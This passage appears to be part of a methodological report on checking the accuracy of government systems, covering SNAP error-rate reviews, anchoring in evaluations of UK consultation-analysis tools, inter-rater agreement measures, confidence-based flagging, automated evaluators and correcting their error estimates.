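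Some of the changes may have been correct, but the second review was biased because it covered only cases already labelled as errors. If the benefits agency sent its six bad summaries to a committee and the committee cleared two, the error rate would fall from 2% to 1.3%. The committee could not raise the rate, because it would not see the 294 summaries labelled good, some of which might contain errors that the first evaluator missed. In one state, such a committee received 53 error cases and reduced or removed the errors in 16, which lowered the state's reported rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

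In the seven audited states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. The Food and Nutrition Service, the part of USDA that runs SNAP, objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors accepted that other factors may have contributed, but found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops. One state's SNAP director told them that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

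The Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* describes Virginia's later admission that a consultant trained the state's reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The reviewers told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity. Their manager pressured them to comply and, according to the reviewers, threatened to dismiss them.

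By the time the Department of Justice published *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*, the federal government had settled with eight state agencies and the consultant and recovered more than $67 million. Tennessee's settlement resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

Consultants could exploit the reviews partly because the written rules left much to judgement. Reviewers had to check 48 elements of each case, such as income and rent. For 43 of these, the federal handbook let them assume that the household's circumstances had not changed unless they found evidence otherwise. The USDA Office of Inspector General considered this a breach of the regulations, which require verification. The Food and Nutrition Service replied that some of the findings rested on a misunderstanding of its policy. If the Inspector General was right, even an honest reviewer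 who followed the handbook would have missed errors.

The problems also affected the national error rate. Harden (2017), in *Statement of Gil Harden*, told a Senate committee that "confidence cannot be placed" in the reported rate. The auditors had found the states' results unsupported, questionable or inaccurate in 27 of the 60 cases they examined. USDA published no national rate for 2015 because some states' data were unreliable. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that seven of the eight states with the lowest rates in 2014 had been clients of the same consultancy.

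### What USDA changed

*Integrity of the SNAP Quality Control System* (Food and Nutrition Service, 2016) gives states new instructions on each of these practices. States that want a second review must apply it to all cases or a sample of them, including those the first reviewer found correct. They may not judge a reviewer's performance by the number of errors found. Committees may discuss individual cases only after the state has sent its results to the federal government, and then only to plan improvements. States must also give notice before hiring consultants to train reviewers, and federal officials may attend the training unannounced.

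State employees still do the first review. The auditors had asked the Food and Nutrition Service to consider using only federal or independent reviewers. The service agreed to reconsider the idea, but cited a 1989 Urban Institute study that found no strong evidence that error rates would differ and estimated that the federal government would pay 16% more. The auditors replied that the study was done before states began hiring these consultants.

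From October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their error rate is 6% or higher. A state will pay 5% of benefits if its rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. States with the very highest rates will start paying later.

Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that the samples are too small to place states in these bands reliably. A typical state's 95% interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle bands. Illinois had an estimated error rate of 9.91% in 2023, with an interval from about 8% to 11.9%. If that estimate were exactly right, a new random sample would put the state in the 10% band about half the time and in the 15% band 46% of the time. USDA's older penalties allow for sampling uncertainty by using the lower end of the interval,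 but the new rule uses the estimate itself.

The new rule could also renew states' incentive to overlook errors, since a state near a boundary could save a great deal of money if its reviewers let a few pass. Random sampling does not prevent this. The 2016 instructions and the federal re-review make it harder, though states evaded similar guidance before.

### Who should employ the evaluators

Agencies that use AI can face a milder version of this conflict. Like Recidiviz, the two British teams evaluated their own products. The Department for Transport had developed its tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and Incubator for AI had developed Consult. Neither competes for a bonus as the states did, and both published their methods in detail. But both have a reason to hope for a good score, as does an official who has promised savings from a new system.

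An evaluator's independence depends on whether the person who pays them, or decides on their promotion, benefits from a low error rate. Outside evaluators aren't automatically independent. The states in the SNAP cases hired outside consultants to bring the error rate down, and a firm that labels outputs for an AI supplier may feel similar pressure if it wants its contract renewed.

Full independence can be expensive, and the people who know a benefit best often work for the agency that runs it. SNAP's second tier could be a model for a cheaper arrangement. The agency's specialists could label the whole sample, while an auditor or another department relabels a random part of it, including outputs that the specialists labelled correct. The auditor should also draw the sample and approve any decision to drop a case. If the auditor finds more errors than the specialists did, the agency can correct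 its estimate, as USDA does when it combines state and federal results.

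## What agreement between evaluators shows, and why blind labelling matters

When an auditor relabels part of a sample, some of the new labels will differ from the originals, even if both people worked carefully. Evaluators of government AI often measure that difference and use it as a benchmark. They conclude that a system does the task about as well as a person if it agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. The comparison is fair only if the people reached their answers independently, but in some prominent British evaluations they started from the system's answer.

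### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two labellers give the same answer. Suppose two evaluators read 100 consultation replies and decide whether each of 10 themes is present, which makes 1,000 decisions:

| | Second evaluator: present | Second evaluator: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: present | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| First evaluator: absent | 35 | 900 | 935 |
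| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The two evaluators agree on 930 of the 1,000 decisions, or 93%, but in 900 of those neither saw the theme. Few of the 10 themes appear in any one reply, so most of the decisions are easy. Of the 100 cases in which at least one evaluator saw a theme, both saw it in only 30.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for what two labellers would reach by chance:

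- Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Each evaluator ticked 6.5% of the boxes. If they had placed those ticks at random, they would both have ticked the same box 0.42% of the time and both left it empty 87.42% of the time, for a total of 87.84% agreement by chance. On the kappa scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa here is (0.93 − 0.8784) ÷ (1 − 0.8784), or about 0.42. If each theme had appeared in half the replies, the same 70 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.86.

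There is no agreed pass mark for kappa. The Department for Transport cites two scales for interpreting it. One calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, while a stricter one calls 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate".

The department also points out that kappa can be low even when labellers mostly agree, if most labels are "absent", and that it is calculated as if labellers guess at random when they are unsure, which professionals rarely do. The department therefore reports raw agreement as well. On one of its test questions, three crowdworkers agreed on 91% of decisions, but a version of kappa for three labellers was only 0.34. Their agreement was 63% on a third measure, which gives present and absent themes equal weight.

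High agreement between labellers shows that their labels are reliable, but the labels may still not be valid. If both labellers started from the same suggested answer, some of their agreement comes from that suggestion.

### How reviewers checked Consult

The Incubator for AI tested Consult on DWP's 2025 consultation about disability benefits. In the test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies, taking a median of 19 seconds each. The screen showed them each reply and a list of themes with Consult's choices already marked, so they were not labelling blind. They changed any choices that seemed wrong and saved the result.

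In the first phase of the test, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 replies to each of the 17 questions. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each reply, up to 5,000 per question.

Second-phase reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of replies, and Consult's F1 score against them was 0.816. In the first phase, pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of replies, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was "at minimum" as good as a human process.

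This comparison favours Consult because the reviewers edited its draft. Suppose a draft contains 100 yes-or-no decisions, and one reviewer changes 20 of them while another changes a different 20. Each reviewer's version matches the draft on 80 decisions, but the two versions match each other on only 60, because they differ wherever either reviewer made a change. The draft therefore appears to agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other. This would be true even if all 40 changes corrected real mistakes, meaning the draft was wrong on 40% of decisions.

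Real reviewers will sometimes make the same change. Each shared change raises their agreement with each other by two percentage points, so they would have to share more than 10 of their 20 changes to agree with each other more than with the draft.

A tool can also come out ahead in a blind test, if its answers fall between those of two people who disagree. But when reviewers edit the tool's draft, even a poor tool is likely to come out ahead, because both reviewers start from the same draft and change only what they object to. A reviewer who saved the draft without reading it would give Consult a perfect score, and any mistake that a reviewer overlooks counts as agreement with the tool.

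The 0.710 is an imperfect benchmark too. The two reviewers began with the same suggestions, which probably made their answers more alike than if they had started from an empty list. The two scores also come from different replies, checked before and after the experts' feedback on the themes. A fairer comparison would take all the scores from the same replies.

The reviewers clearly did more than press "save", since they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498 in the second phase. Replies reviewed in less than five seconds averaged 14 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 70, which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that people spent longer on harder replies. But replies that took 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary speed of four words a second. That still leaves only 12 seconds at most to check the marked themes and consider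 all the unmarked ones.

### The campaign replies

The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on replies sent through a campaign website. The replies answered three questions, one of which asked how losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would affect someone's life. In the first phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other. The two sets of reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other.

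Both reviewers edited Consult's answers, but their scores show slightly more agreement with each other than with Consult, the reverse of what the example of the draft would suggest. This can happen when two people make many of the same corrections, so the reviewers seem to have been willing to overrule a draft they both thought was wrong. They still disagreed often, and the small difference between the scores could be due to chance.

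In the second phase, with 500 replies per question and one reviewer for each, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this a marked improvement and the findings "sufficiently encouraging", but does not explain the rise. The experts' feedback may have produced themes that fitted the replies better, different reviewers may have taken part, or the same reviewers may have made fewer corrections. A second set of reviewers would have shown whether people had also begun to agree with each other. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Consult had improved or its reviewers had become more lenient.

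### Scotland and the water review

Consult's earlier test in Scotland, on a consultation about cosmetic procedures, used the same editing method. Six experts divided the replies between them, with one person checking each. They left the labels on 60% of replies unchanged and took a median of 23 seconds per reply. Consult's F1 against their labels was 0.76. The Incubator for AI compared this with an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other, slightly higher than Consult's score. The Incubator recognised that a benchmark from another consultation was weak and planned to have two people review each reply in future, as it then did for DWP.

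The third test used responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. In *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government said that Consult had matched "human accuracy" and that it agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

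Those two percentages are not comparable, because Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. If "agreed" means choosing identical themes, Consult could match both groups only when they matched each other, which was at most 55% of the time. Its agreement rates with the two groups therefore add up to at most 138% (83% + 55%), or an average of 69%. That would make Consult's lead at most 14 percentage points, not 28. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results, which suggests that they too worked from its answers.

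The Independent Water Commission (2025) said the evaluation provided "assurance of the tool's effectiveness". Of the 50,114 responses the commission received, 48,345 came through campaigns. Consult's scores on campaign responses later varied widely in the DWP test. The commission analysed some of its campaign responses separately.

### One tool, tested blind and through editing

The Department for Transport tested its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) in both ways. For the blind test, people drew up themes and labelled replies without seeing the tool's work. In the live pilots, officials and researchers started from the tool's output and changed what they disagreed with. The tool scored higher on every measure in the pilots:

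| | Blind test | Live pilots, with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding themes: recall | 75% | 90% |
| Finding themes: precision | 50% | 91% |
| Matching replies to themes: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Matching: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Matching: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Matching: raw agreement | 93% | 98% |
| Matching: kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In both tasks, precision rose more than recall. In the blind test, the tool often assigned themes that people had not, and each one counted as an error. In the pilots, reviewers removed very few of the themes the tool had assigned. Anchoring, in which seeing an answer first influences a person's judgement, would produce this pattern. Someone who would not have thought of a theme may still find it reasonable once the tool has suggested it.

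But anchoring cannot explain the whole gap between the two tests, because much else differed between them. The blind matching test covered 11 questions and about 9,100 replies. The pilots covered seven other questions and 720 replies, mostly about rules for booking driving tests. Crowdworkers labelled eight of the 11 blind questions, while social researchers reviewed the pilots. The department had also upgraded the tool's models and improved its methods before the driving test consultation, and thinks this probably explains why the tool did better at finding themes there.

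The themes also had different origins. In the blind matching test, the tool applied themes that people had written. In the pilots, it applied themes that it had drafted and people had revised. Categories may be easier for a tool to apply if it drafted them itself.

Both tests of finding themes included questions from a call for ideas on national transport strategy, and comparing only those questions removes some of these differences. The tool's recall on them averaged about 75% in the blind test (three questions) and 84% in the pilot (19 questions), a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 15 overall. The tests still measured recall differently, since an automated evaluator decided which themes matched in the blind test, while the pilot counted the changes that people made.

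### An experiment on anchoring

To measure anchoring properly, researchers have to keep the tool's answers the same and vary only whether people see them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did this with 410 crowdworkers. Its main test used 200 extracts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each extract with any of 20 themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model.

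GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had an average F1 of 0.47 against people's labels when they worked unaided, and 0.79 when they saw its suggestions as a line of text under the extract. The model's answers were identical in both cases, so the rise came entirely from the change in the human labels. The F1 of Llama, a Meta model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The suggestions also made people agree more with each other. Without help, the five people unanimously chose only 8% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When its suggestions were already highlighted on the form, much as Consult's choices are, the figure was 38%. An agency that saw this much agreement might think its rubric was clear, when the labellers had just accepted the same suggestions.

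GPT-4's suggestions also changed the findings. Unaided, people labelled only four of the 200 extracts as describing a decision based on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. The number rose to 19 when people saw the suggestions, level with the second most common motive. A health department that relied on the assisted labels could have concluded that data mattered far more to these residents than the unaided labels indicated.

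The people who saw suggestions felt more confident about the task but took longer, at 66 to 91 seconds per extract compared with 54 for those without suggestions. Some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the unaided group, so they were not obviously careless.

People in the experiment who were shown a model's answers gave labels much closer to those answers than people who were not, though Schroeder and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the suggestions improved the labels. Crowdworkers may defer to a model more than policy officials, who know the subject and have a stake in the result, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a government department. The British evaluations did not measure it.

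### How well two people agree when they work alone

The Department for Transport compared its researchers with the tool on one question from the transport strategy exercise, and the researchers agreed with each other more than the tool agreed with people. Two researchers separately labelled 50 replies, reaching a kappa of 0.77 and raw agreement of 97%. The tool's kappa with the human labels for that question was 0.60, and its raw agreement was 89%. The researchers had written the list of themes together and discussed new ones as they arose, so they probably understood the categories better than an outsider would. Fifty replies is also a small sample, but the comparison was blind and the researchers were trained.

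The same two researchers then used a faster method for two other questions. Each labelled one question alone and reviewed 10% of the other's work, and their agreement score was 0.99. The questions may have been easier, but the rise from 0.77 suggests that people also defer to a trusted colleague's answers. Checking finished labels differs from labelling the replies independently, whether a person or a machine labelled them first.

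On a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, the tool had a kappa of 0.92 and the researchers had 0.75. The tool's score came from a live pilot in which people edited its answers, so the higher figure may not mean that it did better than the researchers.

The best evidence for the tool comes from the eight blind questions that crowdworkers labelled. On each question, the tool agreed with individual workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. Its kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.56, and theirs from 0.34 to 0.54. The workers had not seen the tool's answers, so anchoring cannot explain this result. However, the workers often disagreed, so their agreement with one another is an easy standard to meet.

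The tool's headline kappa of 0.71 is higher than these figures because, for those eight questions, it measures agreement with the majority label of three workers. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, which makes the labels more consistent, but it also hides how often one of the three workers disagreed.

### The evaluators' defence

Both British teams point out that human labels are an imperfect standard because experts can legitimately disagree. A tool could therefore be marked down for a reasonable interpretation.

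Research on American consultations supports this. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models analyse 1,260 public comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the food aid programme. Given a list of themes written by nutrition experts, the models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91–93% accuracy, but identified its main theme with only 41–70% accuracy. All four chose the same theme for just 30% of comments. For example, a shop worker's complaint about having to display a minimum number of perishable items could be read as being about waste, the burden on small businesses or unworkable rules. Najera and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep the different readings instead of treating one as correct.

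Some disagreements are still plain errors. Researchers who reviewed the transport department's tool found that it sometimes misclassified the sentiment of a reply or assigned a theme without enough evidence. An agency has to examine the disagreements to find out how many are errors like these.

The evaluators also argue that small differences in labelling rarely affect policy, because officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. In the DWP test, reviewers' changes moved the 140 more common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only four moved by more than two places. In Scotland, themes usually moved by about one place, but on one question the top two swapped. The reviewers' edits reduced Consult's leading theme from 318 replies to 250 and increased the runner-up from 277 to 329.

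Those rankings compare Consult's answers with edited versions of the same answers, so anchoring could make them look more stable than they are. The transport department's blind test is better evidence. The tool's rankings and the human labellers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The lowest correlation, 0.51, was for the question on which the two researchers had agreed with each other more than the tool had agreed with them. Two-thirds of the themes for that question were almost equally common, so small differences in the counts could reorder them.

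The tool's rankings seem good enough in most cases for a broad account of what people said. The transport department advises its officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, partly because the people who choose to reply to a consultation do not represent the public. It has its reviewers spend most of their time checking the list of themes, and makes a formal check of the matching optional.

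A ranking of themes can be stable and still omit important points. A point that only a few people make in a consultation can matter a great deal, but the DWP analysis left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies, because small changes in their counts can move them many places. Rankings also omit any point that is not on the list of themes. In Scotland, reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of replies, often because they thought a point was missing from the list.

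### Keeping the first judgement blind

Editing a tool's output is useful because it shows how much work the tool leaves for staff and draws on the knowledge of people who understand the policy. The tool's suggestions can also remind labellers of something they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt*, a study in which people and language models labelled text in several languages, the model marked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a comment about vegetarian food, which the human labellers had failed to do.

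Agencies can get this benefit without losing independent labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people saw the model's answers only after recording their own. An expert then reviewed the cases where the two differed. If an agency keeps both the first label and the final one, it can see how often people changed their minds and in which direction.

Najera and colleagues followed a similar sequence with one human labeller and 40 comments. After seeing the models' labels, the labeller changed 21 of their own, and twelve of the new labels resembled one that a model had already given. The labeller first described one comment, from a trainee dietitian who supported the rule, as being about the health of poorer people. After reading a quotation that a model had picked out, the labeller decided the comment was about everyone's health, which may be a better reading. The labeller might have made some of the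 21 changes anyway, since nobody tested a second look without the models' help.

A tool's score depends on which labels it is compared with. Against the blind labels, a tool is marked wrong whenever it is right and the person made a mistake. The revised labels correct some of those mistakes but may be biased towards the tool's answers. If an agency publishes both scores, readers can see how much the choice of labels changes the result.

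The main objection to blind labelling is that it takes longer than checking a tool's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time, but their labellers were new to the task, and an official who knows the themes well may check a marked list faster than they could fill in an empty one. An agency could limit the extra time by hiding the tool's answers for a random tenth of the replies. In the second phase of the DWP test, that would have produced about 7,000 blind labels. The difference between Consult's score on those replies and on the rest would have measured anchoring among DWP's own reviewers. If two people had labelled each of those replies, the department could also have compared Consult with each person, and the two people with each other, on the same replies.

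Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. Under its *innovation and prototyping* plan, the UK government intends to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. That testing could include a blind comparison of this kind.

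## How software chooses which outputs a person sees

DWP had 125 people check the replies to its consultation, but few agencies can have people read everything their systems produce. Many use software to pick out the outputs that seem to need attention. The software may select them by confidence score, disagreement between models, the stakes of the case or an automated evaluator's rating, but each of these methods misses some errors.

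### Confidence scores

Since 2014, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used a model's confidence to decide which workplace injury codes its staff assign. Employers describe injuries in their own words, for example that a sanitation worker slipped on a wet floor and fractured an arm. BLS turns each description into codes for details such as the occupation, the type of injury and the part of the body. A model estimates the probability that each code is right. BLS accepts the codes with a probability above a threshold, and staff assign the rest.

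Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the bureau chose its threshold. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases. To find the threshold that gave the best overall quality, the bureau combined the model's codes above each possible threshold with the ordinary human codes below it, and compared the result with the experts' codes. Sending more cases to people would not always have improved quality, because the model was more accurate than the ordinary human process on all five types of code. For occupations, the model matched the experts 74.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the human process.

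The method depends on the model being calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the codes to which it gives a 90% probability are right. Measure reports that this was roughly true of the bureau's model at the time. Even with a calibrated model, if BLS accepted 1,000 codes with a probability of 95% each, about 50 would be wrong and no one would look at them. The bureau therefore also holds back a sample of cases and keeps reassessing it.

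BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* reports that the model assigned about 85% of all codes for 2019 and 92% for 2021–22. The share fell to 81% for 2023, when BLS adopted a new classification and could not translate all its old training examples into the new codes. More cases fell below the threshold, so staff did more of the coding.

Language models also produce a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The Department for Transport expected these probabilities to show when its consultation tool was likely to have matched a reply to the wrong theme. But in every true-or-false decision the team tested, the model gave its answer a probability close to 100%, even when reviewers judged the answer wrong. According to the department, the probability measures how likely the model is to write "True" after its instructions, not how likely the theme is to be in the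 reply. If the tool had sent only low-probability decisions to a person, it would have sent almost none.

### One threshold and eight set-ups

Yorke tested how much a confidence rule depends on how an agency sets up its model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of Parliament had asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Yorke then compared the model's labels with those that human coders had already assigned.

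Yorke analysed eight set-ups of the same model. The default included descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six examples. Other set-ups left out the examples, named the historical period or had the model reason step by step before answering. A department could reasonably have chosen any of them.

The set-ups were almost equally accurate, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups. Even when Yorke ran the same default set-up five times, 5.4% of questions changed label at least once.

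Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a selected point in its answer.

| Set-up | Outputs flagged | Accuracy of all outputs | Accuracy of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

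Across all eight set-ups, the share of questions flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. With the default, reviewers would have received 432 questions, including about two-thirds of those where the model disagreed with the human coders. With step-by-step reasoning, they would have received about 11 questions, although the model disagreed with the coders on nearly 380.

The way the score is measured may explain part of this gap. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the score can be taken before the final answer, so it may not describe that answer. Yorke therefore does not conclude that reasoning makes models more confident. A department could easily draw that conclusion by mistake, and it would not notice the error from the accuracy figures, because they barely change.

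Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have corrected. It covers one task and one family of models, and Yorke reports no results for newer models, which may be more accurate or produce more useful scores. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other agencies' results, but any agency can repeat the test on its own system whenever it changes the model or instructions.

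### Disagreement between models

An agency can also run several models, or several set-ups of one model, and send a case to a person when their answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, this rule would have flagged 291 questions. All eight set-ups agreed on the other 908. The default set-up was right on 79.0% of those, compared with 69.6% of the full set. Its accuracy rose because removing the disputed questions left an easier set, not because any label changed, so an agency that reported 79% as its system's accuracy would be overstating it.

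On 191 of those 908 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same label, but the human coders chose a different one. The default set-up differed from the human coders on about 365 questions, so sending a person only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would have missed more than half of these. Set-ups of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

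Shared errors can be one-sided, as they were for the topic "Public Lands". Human coders had assigned 60 questions to this topic. The eight set-ups gave those questions 480 labels, of which 440 were for other topics, most often International Affairs or Government Operations. All eight agreed on the label for about half of the 60 questions. Reviewers who saw only disputed questions would have missed these, and Public Lands would have looked like a smaller concern in Parliament than the human labels suggest.

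Disagreement is more useful for finding ambiguous cases. One question from 2006 concerned domestic violence and a local refuge that was running out of money. The human coders and five set-ups labelled it Law and Crime, while three set-ups labelled it Social Welfare. Both labels are reasonable, and a reviewer could record both.

Models that work differently should share fewer errors. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data*, an earlier study of the BLS survey, compared a model that used single words with one that used two-word sequences, and considered sending cases to staff when the two models' predictions differed. Yorke's original experiment included a set-up with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but the data needed for this analysis survive for only eight of the 17 set-ups, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

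Agencies can also settle disagreements between models without a person. The transport department's tool applies a theme to a reply only if a majority of its language models select it. This improved the results, especially the ranking of themes. But a two-to-one vote produces the same output as a unanimous one, so an agency that wants to use disagreement to decide which outputs a person sees has to keep the individual votes.

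### The stakes of the case

Some cases may need human review even when the model's confidence is high, because an error would do serious harm or the model's training data included nothing like them. For 2020, BLS sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to its staff, since the illness was new and common. It later added those cases to the training data and went back to handling similar ones automatically.

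Software can apply a rule like this even if the model does not flag when a case is unfamiliar, but only if there is a sign that the software can detect. For example, a search for "covid" and "corona" would miss text saying that an employee "caught the virus on the ward".

The stakes can also change partway through a case. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a test of a system that takes orders for a coffee company. The customer asks what is in the basket, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the system to confirm the order anyway. A rule that classed coffee orders as low-risk would let the order through without human review. Similarly, someone writing to a benefits office about a change of address may mention that they have fled a violent partner. If the office judges the stakes by the type of letter, staff may not see that sentence in time.

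### The errors outside the flagged cases

Suppose a system checks 10,000 benefit claims for errors and flags 500. Reviewers examine all 500 and confirm that 300 are wrong. Precision is therefore 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. The reviewers have not looked at the other 9,500 claims, so their records are the same whether the system misses a few errors or most of them:

| | If 2% of unflagged claims are wrong | If 10% of unflagged claims are wrong |
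|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 300 | 300 |
| Errors missed | 190 | 950 |
| Recall | 61% | 24% |

The agency can find out which column is closer to the truth only by checking a random sample of the unflagged claims. If it found six errors in a random 300, as in the earlier example of the interview summaries, recall would probably be between 42% and 81%, which is a wide range but excludes 24%.

The gap can grow if the agency uses reviewers' findings to retrain the system. Reviewers don't confirm errors in claims that the system never flags, so the new version may treat such claims as safe. Random checks also supply examples of errors that the old version missed.

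### DWP's hidden control group

DWP uses random checks when it reviews requests for advances, which are early payments to people who cannot wait for their first Universal Credit money. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that scores each request for its risk of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP mixes these with a control group that includes randomly selected requests. It does not show employees the risk scores or tell them which requests the model picked, so they have less reason to treat every request as suspicious.

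In 2024–25 the model was "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than random selection. It could still have found very little of the fraud. Suppose employees rejected flagged requests three times as often as random ones, and the random ones were typical of all requests. The model's share of the fraud that employees can recognise would then be three times the share of requests it flags. If it flagged 1% of requests, it would find about 3% of that fraud, and if it flagged 10%, it would find about 30%. DWP withholds information on how widely it uses the model, so outsiders cannot do this calculation.

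A count of successes also doesn't show what the model missed. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years employees rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more. It estimated fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 at between £0 and £60 million, a range too wide to show how much of the fraud the model catches.

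The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) has a similar gap. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees rejected the flagged requests at the same rate in both groups. The model also flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, and employees confirmed a smaller share of those flags. DWP took both results as reasons to retrain the model. But the rejection rates cover only flagged requests, so they cannot show whether the model overlooks more fraud in the groups it seldom flags. The control group could show this if it is large enough and DWP analyses it in the same way.

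### Automated evaluators

An automated evaluator can read every output and send the doubtful ones to a person. Recidiviz uses one for its meeting notes, and the Government Digital Service uses automated monitoring to flag possible safety and quality problems in GOV.UK Chat for human review. An evaluator has to judge the same things a human reviewer would, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the system it grades.

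Agencies validate an evaluator by having people label a sample of outputs without seeing its results, then comparing those results with the labels. If a "positive" is a bad output, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. The sample needs plenty of both, because two bad outputs give almost no information about sensitivity.

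The transport department built an evaluator to decide whether a theme its tool had found meant the same as one that human analysts had found. Checking a list of 12 themes against a list of 10 takes 120 comparisons, which a person would otherwise have to repeat after every change to the tool. The team refined the evaluator's instructions against human labels and found that yes-or-no questions worked best. The evaluator reached an average F1 of 0.8 on the labelled data, so its mistakes affect the tool's blind scores for finding themes, including the recall of 75%.

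The labels used to improve an evaluator should not also be used for its final test. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tools for building evaluators rarely keep the improvement labels and test labels separate.

Agencies have to repeat the validation because both the model behind the evaluator and the system it grades may change. The transport department found that even small changes to instructions altered its language models' results. Inagaki writes that Recidiviz keeps checking both the tool and its evaluator after launch.

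An evaluator can also detect a problem without anyone being told. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the company behind the coffee-ordering system, had people read 100 test conversations in full. The readers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as the system failing to place orders after customers confirmed them. The automated check that decided whether a conversation passed had flagged none of the 100 conversations.

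The evaluator's written notes help to explain this. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the basket or the confirmation of an order. However, it could score only three things: whether the system understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In 113 of the 114 cases, it marked down the tone. Even those low scores had no effect, because the final check responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. The company could have discovered this by tracking some known defects through the process to see whether they reached a person. These numbers come from one commercial product and may not apply to government systems, but a government rubric could easily have missing categories too.

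### Correcting an evaluator's count

An evaluator's flags give a biased estimate of the error rate, because the evaluator misses some bad outputs and flags some sound ones. If the agency knows how often the evaluator makes each mistake, it can correct the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

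The formula follows from the two ways in which an output can be flagged: it is bad and the evaluator catches it, or it is sound and the evaluator raises a false alarm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this relationship out and solves it for the true rate:

- Flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)
- True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

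Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of outputs. The true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%.

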